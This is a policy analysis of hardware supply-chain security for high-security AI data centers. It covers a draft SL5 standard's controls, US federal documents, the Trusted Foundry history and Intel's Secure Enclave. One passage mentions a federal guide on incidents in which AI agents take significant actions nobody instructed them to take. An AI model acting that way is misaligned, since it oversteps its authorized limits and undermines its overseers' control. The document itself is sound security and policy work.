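Before accepting a delivery, the lab assesses a sample of the accelerators (SR-5(2)). It checks that the host can't read protected memory, that the chip's attestations are valid and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These tests can show that the maker delivered the features in the contract, but they don't cover additions, so an accelerator with a dormant implant could pass all of them.

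The draft also calls for testing by the developer (SA-11), including checks for counterfeits and checks of component origins and configuration settings. For an off-the-shelf product, Boyens and colleagues let the buyer research or request proof that the maker has done such testing. A lab might therefore meet this control by reading a report it cannot verify.

SR-10 covers physical inspection of hardware before it goes into use and periodically afterwards. The draft is more specific than SP 800-161, which tells buyers to look for evidence of tampering without naming methods. Thiergart and colleagues suggest X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. They limit the inspection to critical hardware and leave the lab to decide which parts are critical. NIST's discussion lists signs that should prompt an extra inspection, such as different packaging or a change of factory.

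SP 800-161 also lets a buyer accept commercial products without verification if the buyer has authorized this, for example through a list of approved products. This could undercut the inspections. The draft's own rules on sampling and inspection should take priority for accelerators and other critical parts, but for the rest of the server, a lab could add a product to its list once and never examine another unit.

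SR-11, which covers counterfeits, also calls for labs to use lists of qualified bidders and qualified manufacturers. According to the draft, the government's Trusted Foundry program might help with some components if the government cooperates. Such lists help against distributors selling fake or relabeled chips, but not if an approved manufacturer is itself compromised, as Crypto AG was.

These lists are also weaker than the outside recommendation RAND wanted at SL5. The draft doesn't specify who should write them, so a lab could write its own. The draft also has no equivalent of RAND's SL4 audit of hardware source code or its SL5 requirement for formal proofs. A later version may add them.

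The last control in the sequence is tamper protection (SR-9). It covers every part of an accelerator where weights or other secrets exist unencrypted, and the chip might respond to an attack by erasing its data. A related control, SR-9(1), calls for chip companies to guard against tampering before the lab receives the chip, throughout design, manufacturing and integration, because someone who alters a chip in the factory could bypass every other protection.

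This is the draft's most important sentence on hardware implants, but it places a duty on companies that the standard doesn't bind, so a lab can pass that duty on only by contract. The draft also requires accelerators to accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer (SI-7(10)). That stops a thief who controls the server from installing their own firmware, but it doesn't stop malicious firmware signed with the manufacturer's key. Together, the controls protect a lab much better against someone who intercepts a good chip than against the company that makes it.

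SP 800-161 also suggests varying the carriers, routes and delivery times for shipments from the factory, or sending critical parts to a trusted depot so that the people handling them don't learn who the customer is. This would make it harder to target one lab's shipment, and it is cheap compared with a new chip design. The suggestion falls under control SC-30, which version 0.1 doesn't include.

### How much the lab decides for itself

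The draft doesn't bar any country or company. A GPU made in one country, on a board assembled in another with firmware written in a third, could pass if the lab assesses the risk and accepts it. The closest the draft comes to a nationality rule is NIST's discussion of SR-6, which lists foreign ownership, control or influence as a factor in a review.

This seems to be deliberate. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that there was no time to move the supply chain to the United States or to rely entirely on American staff, and that other controls would have to compensate. The SL5 network design reflects that view by including hardware limits on outgoing data, like those RAND proposed for SL4. These limits don't address sabotage, which the draft relies on other controls to prevent.

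In its acquisition and supply-chain controls, the draft fills in none of the blanks in NIST's text. The guidance narrows some of the choices, but these remain with the lab:

| Control | What the lab decides |
|---|---|
| SR-13, supplier inventory | Which companies count as tier one, and how often to update the list |
| SR-6, supplier assessment | How often to repeat a formal review |
| SR-3(1), diverse supply | Which parts need more than one source |
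| SA-21, developer screening | Which products' developers to screen |
| SA-20, custom development | Which parts are too risky to buy |
| SA-11, developer testing | How deep the maker's tests should go |
| SR-5(2), assessment before acceptance | How many accelerators to sample |
| SR-10, physical inspection | Which hardware to inspect, and how often |

A lab with 100,000 accelerators could test two of them or 20,000 and still follow the draft's instruction to assess a sample. An outside reader who learns that two labs follow the draft therefore knows very little about how their protection compares.

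The hardware supply chain seems to be the part of the standard that has had the least work. Thiergart and colleagues leave blanks here, but give numbers for the encryption devices, the shielding and the intervals between staff screenings. Their list of open questions has a heading for supply-chain security, but both entries under it concern the screening of data that a model will read, not hardware suppliers. The blanks are still defensible, because NIST designed its controls for each user to adapt, and a number chosen too early could commit labs to years of useless work.

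The draft doesn't require anyone outside the lab to confirm compliance. It bases its building requirements on ICD 705, the US intelligence community's standard for rooms that hold its most sensitive material, but makes the lab's chief security officer or site security manager the accrediting authority. That person would often work for executives who want the facility open. Thiergart and colleagues themselves question whether private self-certification provides meaningful assurance. They name no certifier for the supplier controls, although NIST's text allows an independent party to carry out the reviews.

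Some of these requirements may change. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives June 4, 2026 as the date of an update, but the standard is still version 0.1. The paper invites feedback on each control but doesn't list the update's changes or the comments received.

Version 0.1 is explicitly a partial overlay, and the complete one will build on IL6 and the federal cloud rules that IL6 incorporates. Some of those rules are already firmer than the draft. According to myctrl.tools, the federal cloud program's settings for SR-6 require a supplier review at least once a year. Vendors also have to build and test their systems in line with NIST SP 800-171, a set of security rules for government contractors, or something comparable. An auditor could check both requirements today. A yearly review would still be a weak requirement for a standard meant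 to defend against OC5 attackers, and the complete standard would have to set its own sample size for accelerators.

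## What the US government has asked for and published

The federal government can write hardware rules into its contracts or into law, while RAND and the SL5 Task Force can only advise. The government has called for standards for high-security AI data centers, but its main public documents up to early December 2026 do not specify a test that a server must pass before entering one.

### Standards for military and intelligence data centers

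In a short passage, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) calls for standards for high-security data centers used by the military and intelligence agencies. The White House expects these agencies to use AI on some of the government's most sensitive data, so it wants the facilities to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". This wording is close to RAND's description of an OC5 attacker.

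The White House recommends creating new technical standards for high-security AI data centers and getting more agencies to run AI on computer systems approved for classified information. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are to lead the standards work jointly. They are to work with industry and, where appropriate, with federally funded research centers, several of which RAND runs. Neither recommendation mentions hardware or suppliers or sets a deadline.

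The passage is about data centers where agencies deploy models, and it doesn't mention those where private labs train them. The phrase "high-security AI data centers" is broad enough that agencies could apply it to a lab's training cluster, but the heading and the reasoning both concern government use. In a different passage, the White House recommends that defense, homeland security and intelligence officials help leading AI developers protect their innovations from hackers and insiders, but it sets no conditions there on what the labs buy.

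Who made the network cards matters more for a data center that processes raw intelligence than for a lab guarding its model weights, because a cap on outgoing data gives the data center much less protection. RAND's suggested cap makes stealing a full set of weights very slow, but the 50 gigabytes a year it allows for a one-terabyte model could carry 500,000 documents of 100 kilobytes each. The White House doesn't mention this difference.

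### Keeping adversaries' equipment out

The plan does address hardware, in a section about faster permits for data centers, chip factories and power plants. The White House says the country must not build this infrastructure with adversaries' technology that could undermine its lead in AI. It recommends that the domestic AI computing stack be "built on American products" and that the infrastructure supporting AI development, such as energy and telecommunications, be free of foreign adversaries' information and communications technology, including software and "relevant hardware".

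This covers many more facilities than the passage on military and intelligence use. It extends to AI data centers across the United States, including those that private companies build for commercial work, but not to American models running in data centers abroad.

The White House plan doesn't define an American product. The GPUs in the eight-GPU server from the earlier sections are made abroad, so they qualify only if an American design is enough. If the chips must come from an American factory, the memory sealed in the same package could also fail if it came from South Korea. Federal purchasing law has its own tests for a domestic product, but the plan doesn't refer to any of them. The White House probably meant that an American design is enough, because it calls the United States the world leader in computing hardware while also saying that chip manufacturing has to return to US soil.

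The part about adversaries is easier to apply because Commerce Department rules already use the same term and list China and Russia as foreign adversaries. Those rules cover companies under an adversary's jurisdiction as well as companies it owns. If the White House meant the same thing, a reputable American firm's factory in China could fail this test, even though its products could pass RAND's SL3 rule.

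Read literally, though, the ban on adversaries' technology applies to the energy and telecommunications systems around the computing, and the servers only have to be "American products". That reading might allow an American company's server to contain a management controller with Chinese firmware. The White House is unlikely to have wanted looser rules for servers than for power equipment. An agency turning this passage into a regulation would have to decide whether the ban covers servers and which hardware is "relevant".

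No agency has the job of doing that, because this recommendation, unlike the one on standards, doesn't name a lead body. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the plan also isn't formally binding and doesn't require federal agencies or private companies to take specific actions. A lab could buy hardware that fails both parts of the passage without violating the plan, although general bans, such as the one on federal contractors using Huawei equipment, would still apply.

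### The January 2025 order

President Biden's Executive Order 14141 of January 2025 directed the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal land to companies for very large AI data centers. In return, a developer would have to buy what the administration called an appropriate share of American-made semiconductors, and its application had to describe how it would secure the site.

These terms would have bound only the companies that took a lease, but for those companies they would have had more force than anything in the Action Plan, because the government could have enforced them as a landlord. The word "appropriate" was no more precise than "American products", but officials would have had to settle on a figure before signing a lease.

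The chip condition would have done more to support American factories and protect against a cut-off of foreign supply than to protect against implants. A data center that bought half its accelerators from a US factory would still have bought the other half from abroad, and a thief may need only one compromised machine. A chip's American origin also did not determine who packaged it, mounted it on a board or wrote its firmware.

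President Trump revoked the order in July 2025 through his own order on data center permits. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists that permitting order among the three he signed alongside the plan. The White House still recommends making federal land available for data centers, but without the condition on American chips.

### NIST's draft leaves the supply chain for later

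NIST has done most of the public work on the standards. In July 2026 it held a two-day online workshop, organized with the Pentagon's high-performance computing program. The event's web page, *Securing AI Data Center* (NIST, 2026), describes the workshop as part of an effort to develop secure AI data center standards and lists the supply chain among the topics. On the agenda, the supply chain is the subject of one of four discussion sessions held in the same 75-minute slot, and no talk mentions it in the title. An official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave the opening remarks, so three of the four lead bodies named by the White House were involved in some way. The fourth, the National Security Council, isn't on the agenda.

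Four days after the workshop, NIST published SP 800-239, the draft on AI data centers by Guo and Tomlinson. The draft analyzes threats and makes some basic recommendations, and Guo and Tomlinson expect it to "lay the groundwork" for later guidelines. They cite the Action Plan's call for new standards, and Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's alert, generously describes the draft as implementing that call. A year after the White House had asked for a standard, Guo and Tomlinson concluded that AI data center security lacked established standards, guidelines and best practices.

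The draft covers what Guo and Tomlinson call the computing environment, which includes the processors, data storage, and systems for access and management. They leave out the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain, and staff. A "correlative initiative", which they don't name, is to cover these.

They describe a supply-chain threat in which states and other attackers target servers, accelerators and networking equipment to install backdoors, steal intellectual property or prepare sabotage. Guo and Tomlinson add that intense demand has shortened the time between hardware generations and left the industry with a concentrated, poorly secured supply chain.

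None of the draft's six groups of recommendations covers how an operator should choose or check a supplier. The closest advice is to use a hardware root of trust and confidential computing. Both depend on trusting the chip's maker, and the draft includes no way to judge that company.

NIST's record for the draft also doesn't link it to any control family in SP 800-53, whereas the SL5 draft is an overlay on that catalogue.

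### Who would have to follow it

Private companies may use SP 800-239 voluntarily. The law under which NIST writes these guidelines exempts national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems expressly approve applying the guidelines. National security systems include those used for intelligence work and for commanding military forces. Many of the data centers the White House had in mind would be such systems, so NIST's eventual standard wouldn't automatically apply to them.

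The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could adopt NIST's work or write their own rules, which they might classify. They may therefore already have a standard, even though none is public. But private labs and chip companies without access to a classified standard couldn't design to it, so it would do little for the wider market.

Voluntary guidance can also become compulsory through contracts. Wiley Rein notes that this has happened with both NIST publications that the SL5 draft relies on. Federal contractors have to implement SP 800-53 under purchasing regulations and the government's cloud program, and some procurements require SP 800-161. If an agency put the current text of SP 800-239 into a contract, the contractor would get advice on access, monitoring and recovery from faults, but no requirements on where its hardware came from.

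### The missing initiative and the comment deadline

The most likely candidate for the related initiative is a project called "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework". Tomlinson, who works at CAISI, was due to give a talk with that title at the workshop, immediately before Guo's talk on the draft. The title fits the draft, which describes a framework for the entire data center as "an ongoing effort" that will probably include the draft's guidelines for the computing environment. Tomlinson also chaired the workshop session on construction and physical security, two of the subjects that the draft leaves out. This evidence is circumstantial, and the agenda doesn't describe the talk.

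Comments on the draft closed on September 25, 2026. As of early December, NIST doesn't seem to have published a revised version, a final version or a companion document on the supply chain. Ten weeks is a short time for NIST to finalize a draft, so the lack of a new document doesn't suggest that work has stopped. But a lab ordering hardware at the end of 2026 has no federal standard to put in the purchase contract.

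In October 2026, the same part of NIST released its next publication, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, jointly with NSA and CISA. NIST's center appears there as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name. The agencies set out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take. The practices cover preparing for, detecting, stopping and reporting such incidents, but not hardware suppliers.

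The law firm WilmerHale's *Data Center Security*, published at the end of October 2026, advises data center developers to establish for themselves where equipment, firmware and software were designed, made, assembled and programmed, where they will be updated and serviced, and who ultimately owns or controls each vendor. This goes much further down the supply chain than the tier-one inventory that would satisfy the SL5 draft. The advice covers power, cooling, control, security and network systems, but not the AI servers themselves.

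WilmerHale also highlights several federal requirements that do bind developers: reviews of foreign investment, a Justice Department program on access to sensitive data, and export controls. These govern who may own part of a facility, who may see certain data in it, and where its chips may go afterwards, but they don't involve testing the hardware that comes in.

### What Congress requires of the Pentagon and its contractors

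Congress created firmer duties, though for fewer companies, in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the annual defense policy law, which took effect in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (US Congress, 2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI that the Pentagon acquires. The Secretary must then change the Pentagon's purchasing regulations, or take similar action, so that contractors have to follow the framework. Matthew Ferraro, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, calls this an important first.

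The requirements will apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI under an agreement with the Pentagon. Labs with no such agreement are unaffected, as are chip designers whose only connection is that a contractor's data center uses their GPUs. Section 1513 does not require contractors to pass the requirements on to their suppliers, although the Pentagon could add such a term when it writes the regulations.

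It is less clear how far the duties extend inside a lab that does sell to the Pentagon. The protected technology includes the weights, source code and training data of the system the Pentagon acquires, and "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying it. A lab that trained a model specially for the Pentagon would probably have to protect the training cluster as well, but one that sold access to an existing commercial model could argue that it hadn't developed the model under the contract. Congress gave that argument some support by telling the Pentagon to tailor its rules narrowly to each contractor's work.

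Section 1513 covers hardware only briefly. The framework has to cover supply-chain risks, "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks", and tampering by adversaries. The item on tampering is broad enough to include a genuine chip with a malicious circuit added to its design, which isn't a counterfeit. Congress named no country or company to avoid and specified no inspection. The list of protected components contains only software, data and technical information, so it is debatable whether even a server counts as a component.

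The strictest tier of requirements may matter more than the supply-chain provisions. The Pentagon must prioritize the most capable AI systems that attackers are likely to target, and the strictest tier must provide protection similar to that of national security systems. The NSA already advises departments that run national security systems to perform acceptance tests on their servers. The Pentagon could ask for the same tests on a lab's servers without inventing a new one, although these tests still depend on trusting the manufacturer.

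Congress also wants the framework to draw on NIST's SP 800 series and to extend existing programs such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which the Pentagon uses to check its contractors' security. That program already uses outside assessors for some contracts, so a sourcing rule added to it could get an independent check, which the SL5 draft doesn't require. The drawback of building on NIST's series is that SP 800-161 is written for organizations of every kind, and NIST hasn't published the part of its data center work that should cover AI hardware suppliers.

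Companies that oppose a strict sourcing rule could also cite the text of the law. Congress told the Secretary to consider costs and benefits, and specifically to weigh any slowing of AI development against the reduction in risk. A requirement to keep better records of suppliers would probably pass that test easily, but a rule that delayed a contractor's data center by a year would be harder to justify.

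Section 1513 sets no deadline for finishing the framework. It requires only a progress report to Congress within 180 days (by June 16, 2026) and a timetable in the framework itself. The lack of a deadline is the provision's main practical weakness, because labs have to order new chips long before delivery.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) does set deadlines, but for the Pentagon's own conduct. By the same day in June, the Pentagon had to put in place a department-wide AI security policy that addresses supply-chain attacks, among other threats. By August 31, it had to report to the armed services committees on its current practices and their gaps. The report must assess the risks of AI software, including models from companies based in or operating from foreign countries of concern, but the section does not require a similar assessment of hardware from those countries.

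Neither section requires the Pentagon to publish any of this, so the lack of a public copy doesn't mean the Pentagon missed the deadlines. Outsiders also can't tell whether it has begun to write rules on hardware.

Congress may add to these provisions in the act for fiscal 2027. A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee includes a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for rapidly deploying AI models. The draft itself created no duties, and such early texts often change considerably before a final vote.

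### The documents compared

| Document | Force | Facilities or systems covered | Hardware-sourcing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14141, January 2025 | Bound agencies, and would have bound developers through their leases; revoked in July 2025 | AI data centers that companies would build on leased federal land | An "appropriate share" of American-made semiconductors |
| White House AI Action Plan, passage on high-security data centers | Recommendation | Data centers for military and intelligence use | None |
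| White House AI Action Plan, passage on adversaries' technology | Recommendation, with no lead agency | AI infrastructure in the United States, public or private | "American products" for the computing stack; no foreign-adversary technology in supporting infrastructure |
| SP 800-239 draft by Guo and Tomlinson, July 2026 | Voluntary for companies; applies to national security systems only with approval | The computing environment of AI data centers | None; leaves the supply chain to a related initiative |
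| Congress, Section 1512, December 2025 | Binds the Pentagon | The Pentagon's own AI systems | None; its policy must address supply-chain attacks |
| Congress, Section 1513, December 2025 | Binds the Pentagon now, and contractors once it changes its purchasing rules | AI that contractors develop, deploy, store or host for the Pentagon | None yet; the framework must cover supply-chain risks, including counterfeit parts |

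## The case for restricting suppliers and starting years ahead

People who favor restricting suppliers early think labs can't wait for the government to finish a standard. They argue that later safeguards can't make up for a bad purchase, and that a lab can't replace its hardware quickly once a threat becomes clear. So they say labs and governments have to decide where hardware comes from before anyone trains the models that will need protection.

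### Why the purchase comes first

The argument starts with the draft SL5 standard's warning about chips altered in the factory. Such a chip can pass attestation checks while leaking a cryptographic key, and the lab can't fix that by reinstalling software.

The draft's warning that an altered chip could bypass every other protection is slightly overstated, because a cap on outgoing data would still slow the theft of weights. The argument is strongest where the main worry is sabotage, which a cap can't stop.

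Second, compromised hardware is slow to replace. A lab can often fix a software flaw within days, but if it finds an implant in its GPUs, it needs new ones, and so does everyone else who bought that model. An adversary could make the resulting shortage worse. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report in which the consultancy Gladstone AI claims that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could close a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. Gladstone also expects China to delay the parts needed for repairs. Outsiders can't check those figures because Gladstone redacted the details of the attack. The parts it mentions include generators and transformers, but not accelerators.

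A data center that a lab orders today will probably hold models the lab hasn't trained yet, which may be much more valuable to a thief than its current ones. IAPS, which drew on 21 experts, adds that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than retrofitting it, and is sometimes the only option.

These arguments don't establish who should be allowed to sell the hardware. Thiergart also wants an early start, but would rely on other controls instead of moving the supply chain. The case for restricting suppliers also depends on some suppliers being much safer than others, and on buyers being able to tell which.

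### Nevo's national sprint

Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, has proposed a government program based on this argument. Nevo's essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, calls for a national sprint toward SL5 over two to three years. The National Security Council and the White House science office would lead it, working with the Pentagon, the NSA and the Commerce and Energy departments, among others.

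Nevo thinks the market won't do this alone, because a lab bears only part of the harm from a breach. If an adversary plants a backdoor for use in a future war, the lab's peacetime profits don't fall. A lab that spends heavily on security also puts itself at a disadvantage if its rivals don't.

The sprint covers software, staff, buildings and shared services such as simulated attacks, as well as hardware. The hardware program has four parts:

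| Measure | Who would act |
|---|---|
| Make tamper protection and shielding against emissions cheaper to build into ordinary chips | Agencies would license or release their own technology, and CISA or CAISI would run test facilities |
| Develop components and whole clusters that resist physical attack | The National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with AI and hardware companies |
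| Map the supply chain from factory to installation, including shipping routes | The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Reduce the risks that the map reveals, through lists of trusted suppliers, oversight of foreign parts, domestic production or reserves | The government, with no lead agency named |

Nevo recommends the mapping more firmly than the restrictions. The Commerce Department "should lead" the mapping, but the government "should consider" supplier lists and "potentially" invest in domestic production. The map would show which parts have a single source, which ones an adversary makes or could reach, and what the alternatives cost. Mapping first is sensible because nobody can judge whether a supplier list is affordable without knowing the alternatives. But if the mapping takes a year, a new supplier has one or two years left to begin production before the sprint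 ends.

Nevo gives no separate budget for hardware. The only large figure is "tens of billions" of dollars for full-scale SL5 facilities, which the government would own and run through partnerships with companies, much as it does with the national laboratories. The Pentagon or the Energy Department would first build small pilot sites that run finished models but don't do the main training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design for such sites and suggests that builders could carry it out today with proven technology, although operators would have to accept fixed software and limited connections.

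Nevo calls the aim "optionality". The government would develop the tools now and decide later whether anyone has to use them, so the program wouldn't in itself slow AI development. This works well for research and test facilities, which keep much of their value if nobody needs them for a while, but less well for factories, because a chipmaker without orders has little reason to keep a production line up to date.

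A stockpile has a similar weakness. Nevo compares a reserve of critical AI components to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, but unlike oil, an accelerator might become obsolete after three years in a warehouse. A reserve of spare parts for machines already in service would hold its value better and help directly if an adversary cut off supplies.

### Moving parts out of China

IAPS focuses more narrowly on the key data-center components that now come from China. It wants governments to identify them and shift their production to more trusted places. In the United States, the Commerce Department would identify the components with the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, and would then use two legal tools to discourage Chinese sourcing.

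The Commerce Department could issue a rule under its powers over information and communications technology from foreign adversaries. It could also use its control over chip exports to attach sourcing conditions to export licenses, or to the "validated end user" status that lets approved foreign buyers import controlled goods without a separate license for each order.

The export tool matters because IAPS expects many AI data centers to be built outside the West, where it thinks they will be especially vulnerable. A foreign operator who wanted American accelerators would have to keep certain Chinese parts out of the rest of the building. The White House's passage on adversaries' technology doesn't cover those facilities. But the tool works only while the operator has no good alternative to American chips.

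IAPS considers Chinese-made hardware, such as cables, cooling and power systems, especially risky, but says products made elsewhere may also be susceptible to tampering. Moving production of this equipment out of China would make it harder for Chinese intelligence to reach the factories and for China to withhold spares. The move would change much less for GPUs, because the leading chip factories are mostly in Taiwan. For the harder technical problems, IAPS asks DARPA to appoint new program managers for AI hardware security and physical supply-chain security, a far smaller request than Nevo's facilities.

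### How the Pentagon accredits chip suppliers

The US military has restricted its chip suppliers for more than 20 years. Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) traces the policy to 2003, when Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy secretary of defense, called for a way to secure trusted chips for weapons, intelligence and communications. In 2004 the Pentagon and the NSA set up the Trusted Foundry program. The first foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) in the program was IBM's.

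The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), the Pentagon office that runs the program, bases trust on the integrity of the people and processes behind a chip. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* lists accredited services including design, making the masks that carry a chip's pattern, fabrication, packaging, testing and brokering. A custom chip can therefore stay with accredited companies from design to finished part.

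To win accreditation, a company needs security clearances for its site and staff, controls on its manufacturing process, a plan for tracking who has the chips, and internal and external audits. These criteria appear in NDIA's *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2024), a conference presentation that features an alliance of accredited companies. They go well beyond RAND's SL3 advice to choose a reputable company, because government officials examine how the supplier operates.

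DMEA accreditation covers work only up to the finished chip. DMEA's list doesn't include writing firmware for a management controller or assembling servers, so accreditation could cover the chips in the eight-GPU server but not the companies that turn them into a computer.

The program is also narrow, because the Pentagon's instruction requires an accredited supplier only for chips designed, made or tailored for a specific military use. The requirement doesn't cover a standard commercial GPU, even if the military buys it. The main precedent for restricting supply therefore comes from chips for products such as weapons and radios, which the Pentagon orders in small numbers.

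### When IBM sold its factories

By August 2014 the Pentagon had accredited 64 suppliers, but only IBM offered the leading-edge technology it needed, according to *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015), testimony from GAO, Congress's audit agency. That October, IBM announced it would transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company with foreign owners. The deal closed in July 2015.

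The Pentagon had an agreement with IBM that could be renewed yearly until 2023, but the Potomac Institute found at the time that the Pentagon had no plan for losing access to the chips. The federal committee on foreign investment had approved the sale of the military's only US source of leading-edge chips, according to a U.S. House of Representatives hearing. GAO laid much of the blame on the Pentagon, which had relied on one supplier and hadn't dealt with alternatives when its own advisers raised the problem a decade earlier.

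The Pentagon's clearances and audits gave it no power to keep IBM in the business. That weakness was commercial, and nothing in this history shows that IBM's security was poor. A federal list of trusted AI suppliers would have the same problem if only one company on it made suitable accelerators.

GlobalFoundries kept the program going, but its technology fell behind. Chipmakers label each generation of their manufacturing process in nanometers, and smaller numbers generally mean newer generations. In 2018, when companies were starting to build AI supercomputers, the Pentagon's security rules would have limited its own AI chips to a 90-nanometer process, according to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024), which Congress requested. NVIDIA was already selling AI chips made on a 12-nanometer process.

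The Pentagon accredited a 12-nanometer process at GlobalFoundries' plant in Malta, New York, in 2023 (Electronics360, *GlobalFoundries becomes DoD trusted supplier*, 2023). That was about six years after NVIDIA's chip. The company won a ten-year contract the same year with a ceiling of $3.1 billion, but the initial award was only $17.3 million (GlobalFoundries, 2023).

### From approved factories to evidence about chips

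In May 2020 Mark Lewis, then the Pentagon's director of research and engineering for modernization, said that the trusted foundry model "has failed". His explanation, quoted by DefenceTalk, was mostly financial. The Pentagon bought too few chips for its suppliers to justify new investment, and some of the chips it got were two generations behind commercial ones.

Small orders of advanced chips were uneconomic, according to the National Academies' figures. Developing an advanced chip can cost up to $1 billion, which adds $100,000 to the cost of each chip in an order of 10,000, and $10,000 in an order of 100,000, before manufacturing costs. Many leading chip companies had stopped seeking the Pentagon's business, and some avoided it.

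Lewis also objected on security grounds. MilitarySpot quotes a warning that the biggest threats often come from "the people inside the fence line", whom the Pentagon thinks it has cleared. Lewis instead proposed a "zero trust" approach, in which the buyer assumes no chip is safe and validates everything before using it.

Under the resulting policy, called Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance, or measured assurance, the Pentagon would buy from commercial factories and judge each chip by the evidence about it. Under a Pentagon instruction described by Executive Gov, that evidence includes security features, test results and the use of best practices. The National Academies wanted program managers to be able to buy chips without further review once such a system was in place.

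The Pentagon began building it in July 2020, less than six months before Congress's deadline of January 1, 2021. Officials told the DoD Office of Inspector General that they missed the deadline because of trouble developing and staffing the new procedures, the pandemic, and staff turnover at the Pentagon and the NSA. In 2024 the National Academies put the delay at three years.

A congressional committee also objected to the Pentagon requiring at least as much protection as Trusted Foundry provided, according to an independent review for the U.S. Air Force. The committee feared that this would be an "insurmountable hurdle" because it is hard to prove that any security model works. That concern was reasonable, since clearances and audits describe how a factory runs but don't measure how many implants they would stop.

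The Pentagon still uses accredited suppliers. A review panel later proposed keeping Trusted Foundry for classified chips and using measured assurance for other chips that need strong protection against tampering, according to Executive Gov. A DoD (2023) presentation describes the approach as using trusted suppliers when they are available and other methods when necessary. Recent NSA guidance on custom chips requires accredited suppliers unless a program requests a waiver, according to the chip company Rambus.

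The Pentagon changed course mainly to get modern chips, so its experience is weak evidence that testing protects better than vetting. The National Academies said the Pentagon would have to accept more risk than in the past and reduce that risk where it could. A frontier lab that followed the Pentagon's example would also be accepting more risk to get modern chips.

### Intel's Secure Enclave

Through the Secure Enclave program, the government is trying to get trusted production and modern technology from the same factory. In September 2024 it awarded Intel up to $3 billion for the program (Intel, 2024). The money comes from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories.

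In *Intel Secure Enclave*, Intel's Gena Gleason describes the program as a "protected overlay" on the company's commercial factories. She says it covers design, fabrication and advanced packaging, and that Intel is developing it with the Air Force. Intel can therefore make sensitive chips with the same process as commercial products, whose sales help pay for the next generation. This answers Lewis's complaint about investment, provided that Intel's commercial business stays healthy.

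The preparatory program took almost five years. From late 2021, the Pentagon paid companies to design and run test chips on Intel's leading process, 18A, before the design tools for 18A were ready. Tom's Hardware's *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others* lists Microsoft, IBM, Qualcomm, Boeing and Northrop Grumman among the participants. In July 2026, Intel said the work was complete and customers could move on to Secure Enclave. It did not name those customers, possibly because defense products are secret.

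Intel's foundry still has little commercial business. In the second quarter of 2026, outside customers brought in $293 million, about 5 percent of the foundry's revenue, and the foundry lost $2.1 billion. On November 18, Intel's chief executive announced the first outside customer for the 18A chip process, again without naming it. *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the order is for a variant called 18A-P.

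NVIDIA ran test chips under the Pentagon program and later bought $5 billion of Intel stock, but the companies' agreement doesn't commit NVIDIA to making any chips at Intel. Secure Enclave is therefore not yet a source of the GPUs that most labs use. Washington also agreed in 2025 to take a stake of nearly 10 percent in Intel, according to the Arizona Technology Council, so a federal list of trusted suppliers could raise the value of the government's own shares.

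Intel's long preparation supports starting early. Intel already had factories, engineers and federal money, but still took nearly five years to get from launch to tested prototypes. A similar effort for AI accelerators that began in early 2027 and took as long would finish near the end of 2031, at least two years after the SL5 Task Force's target. It might go faster now that 18A exists, but Nevo's estimate of two to three years looks optimistic for anything that requires a new source of advanced chips.

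### Whether a short list helps the attacker

Critics of restricted supply can use the Pentagon's record to argue that a closed group of suppliers falls behind the leading edge. They can also argue that a closed group is easier for attackers to target. DMEA publishes its list of accredited suppliers, so a foreign intelligence service knows which companies to infiltrate. The NIST text in the draft SL5 standard recommends diverse sources partly because they make a supply chain harder to identify and target.

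Supporters have a good reply to the concern that trusted suppliers lag behind the leading edge. The Pentagon's suppliers fell behind because it ordered so few chips, whereas labs use hundreds of thousands of accelerators. A $1 billion development cost spread over 500,000 chips comes to $2,000 each. But a lab that trained its models on accelerators two generations old would struggle to keep up with its rivals, while a radio may work perfectly well with an old chip.

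Whether restricting suppliers would concentrate risk depends on the part. Only a few companies sell leading accelerators, so attackers already have a short list of targets. Requiring those companies to clear their staff and submit to audits would make each one harder to penetrate without adding to the concentration. Many companies make cables and power supplies, and a strict list of approved suppliers could push buyers toward a few of them. For those parts, banning particular high-risk sources would make more sense than approving a short list.

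The accredited companies also argue, in NDIA's presentation, that existing tests for defective and counterfeit parts are inadequate. The presenters have an obvious interest in saying so, and even if they are right, that wouldn't show that accreditation stops implants. The Potomac Institute (2024), which favors a trusted-supplier program, concedes that making chips in the United States won't by itself keep out malware or spyware. The case for accreditation therefore depends on what happens inside the factory, where insiders of the kind Lewis described are still the hardest problem.

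### What a private lab can use

A private lab can't use Trusted Foundry for its own purchases. Thiergart and colleagues note that the program isn't open to private companies unless they are contracting for the government, and DMEA says its foundry and packaging services are for government users. Selling a model to the Pentagon makes a lab a contractor, but doesn't obviously entitle it to order chips for its own commercial data center.

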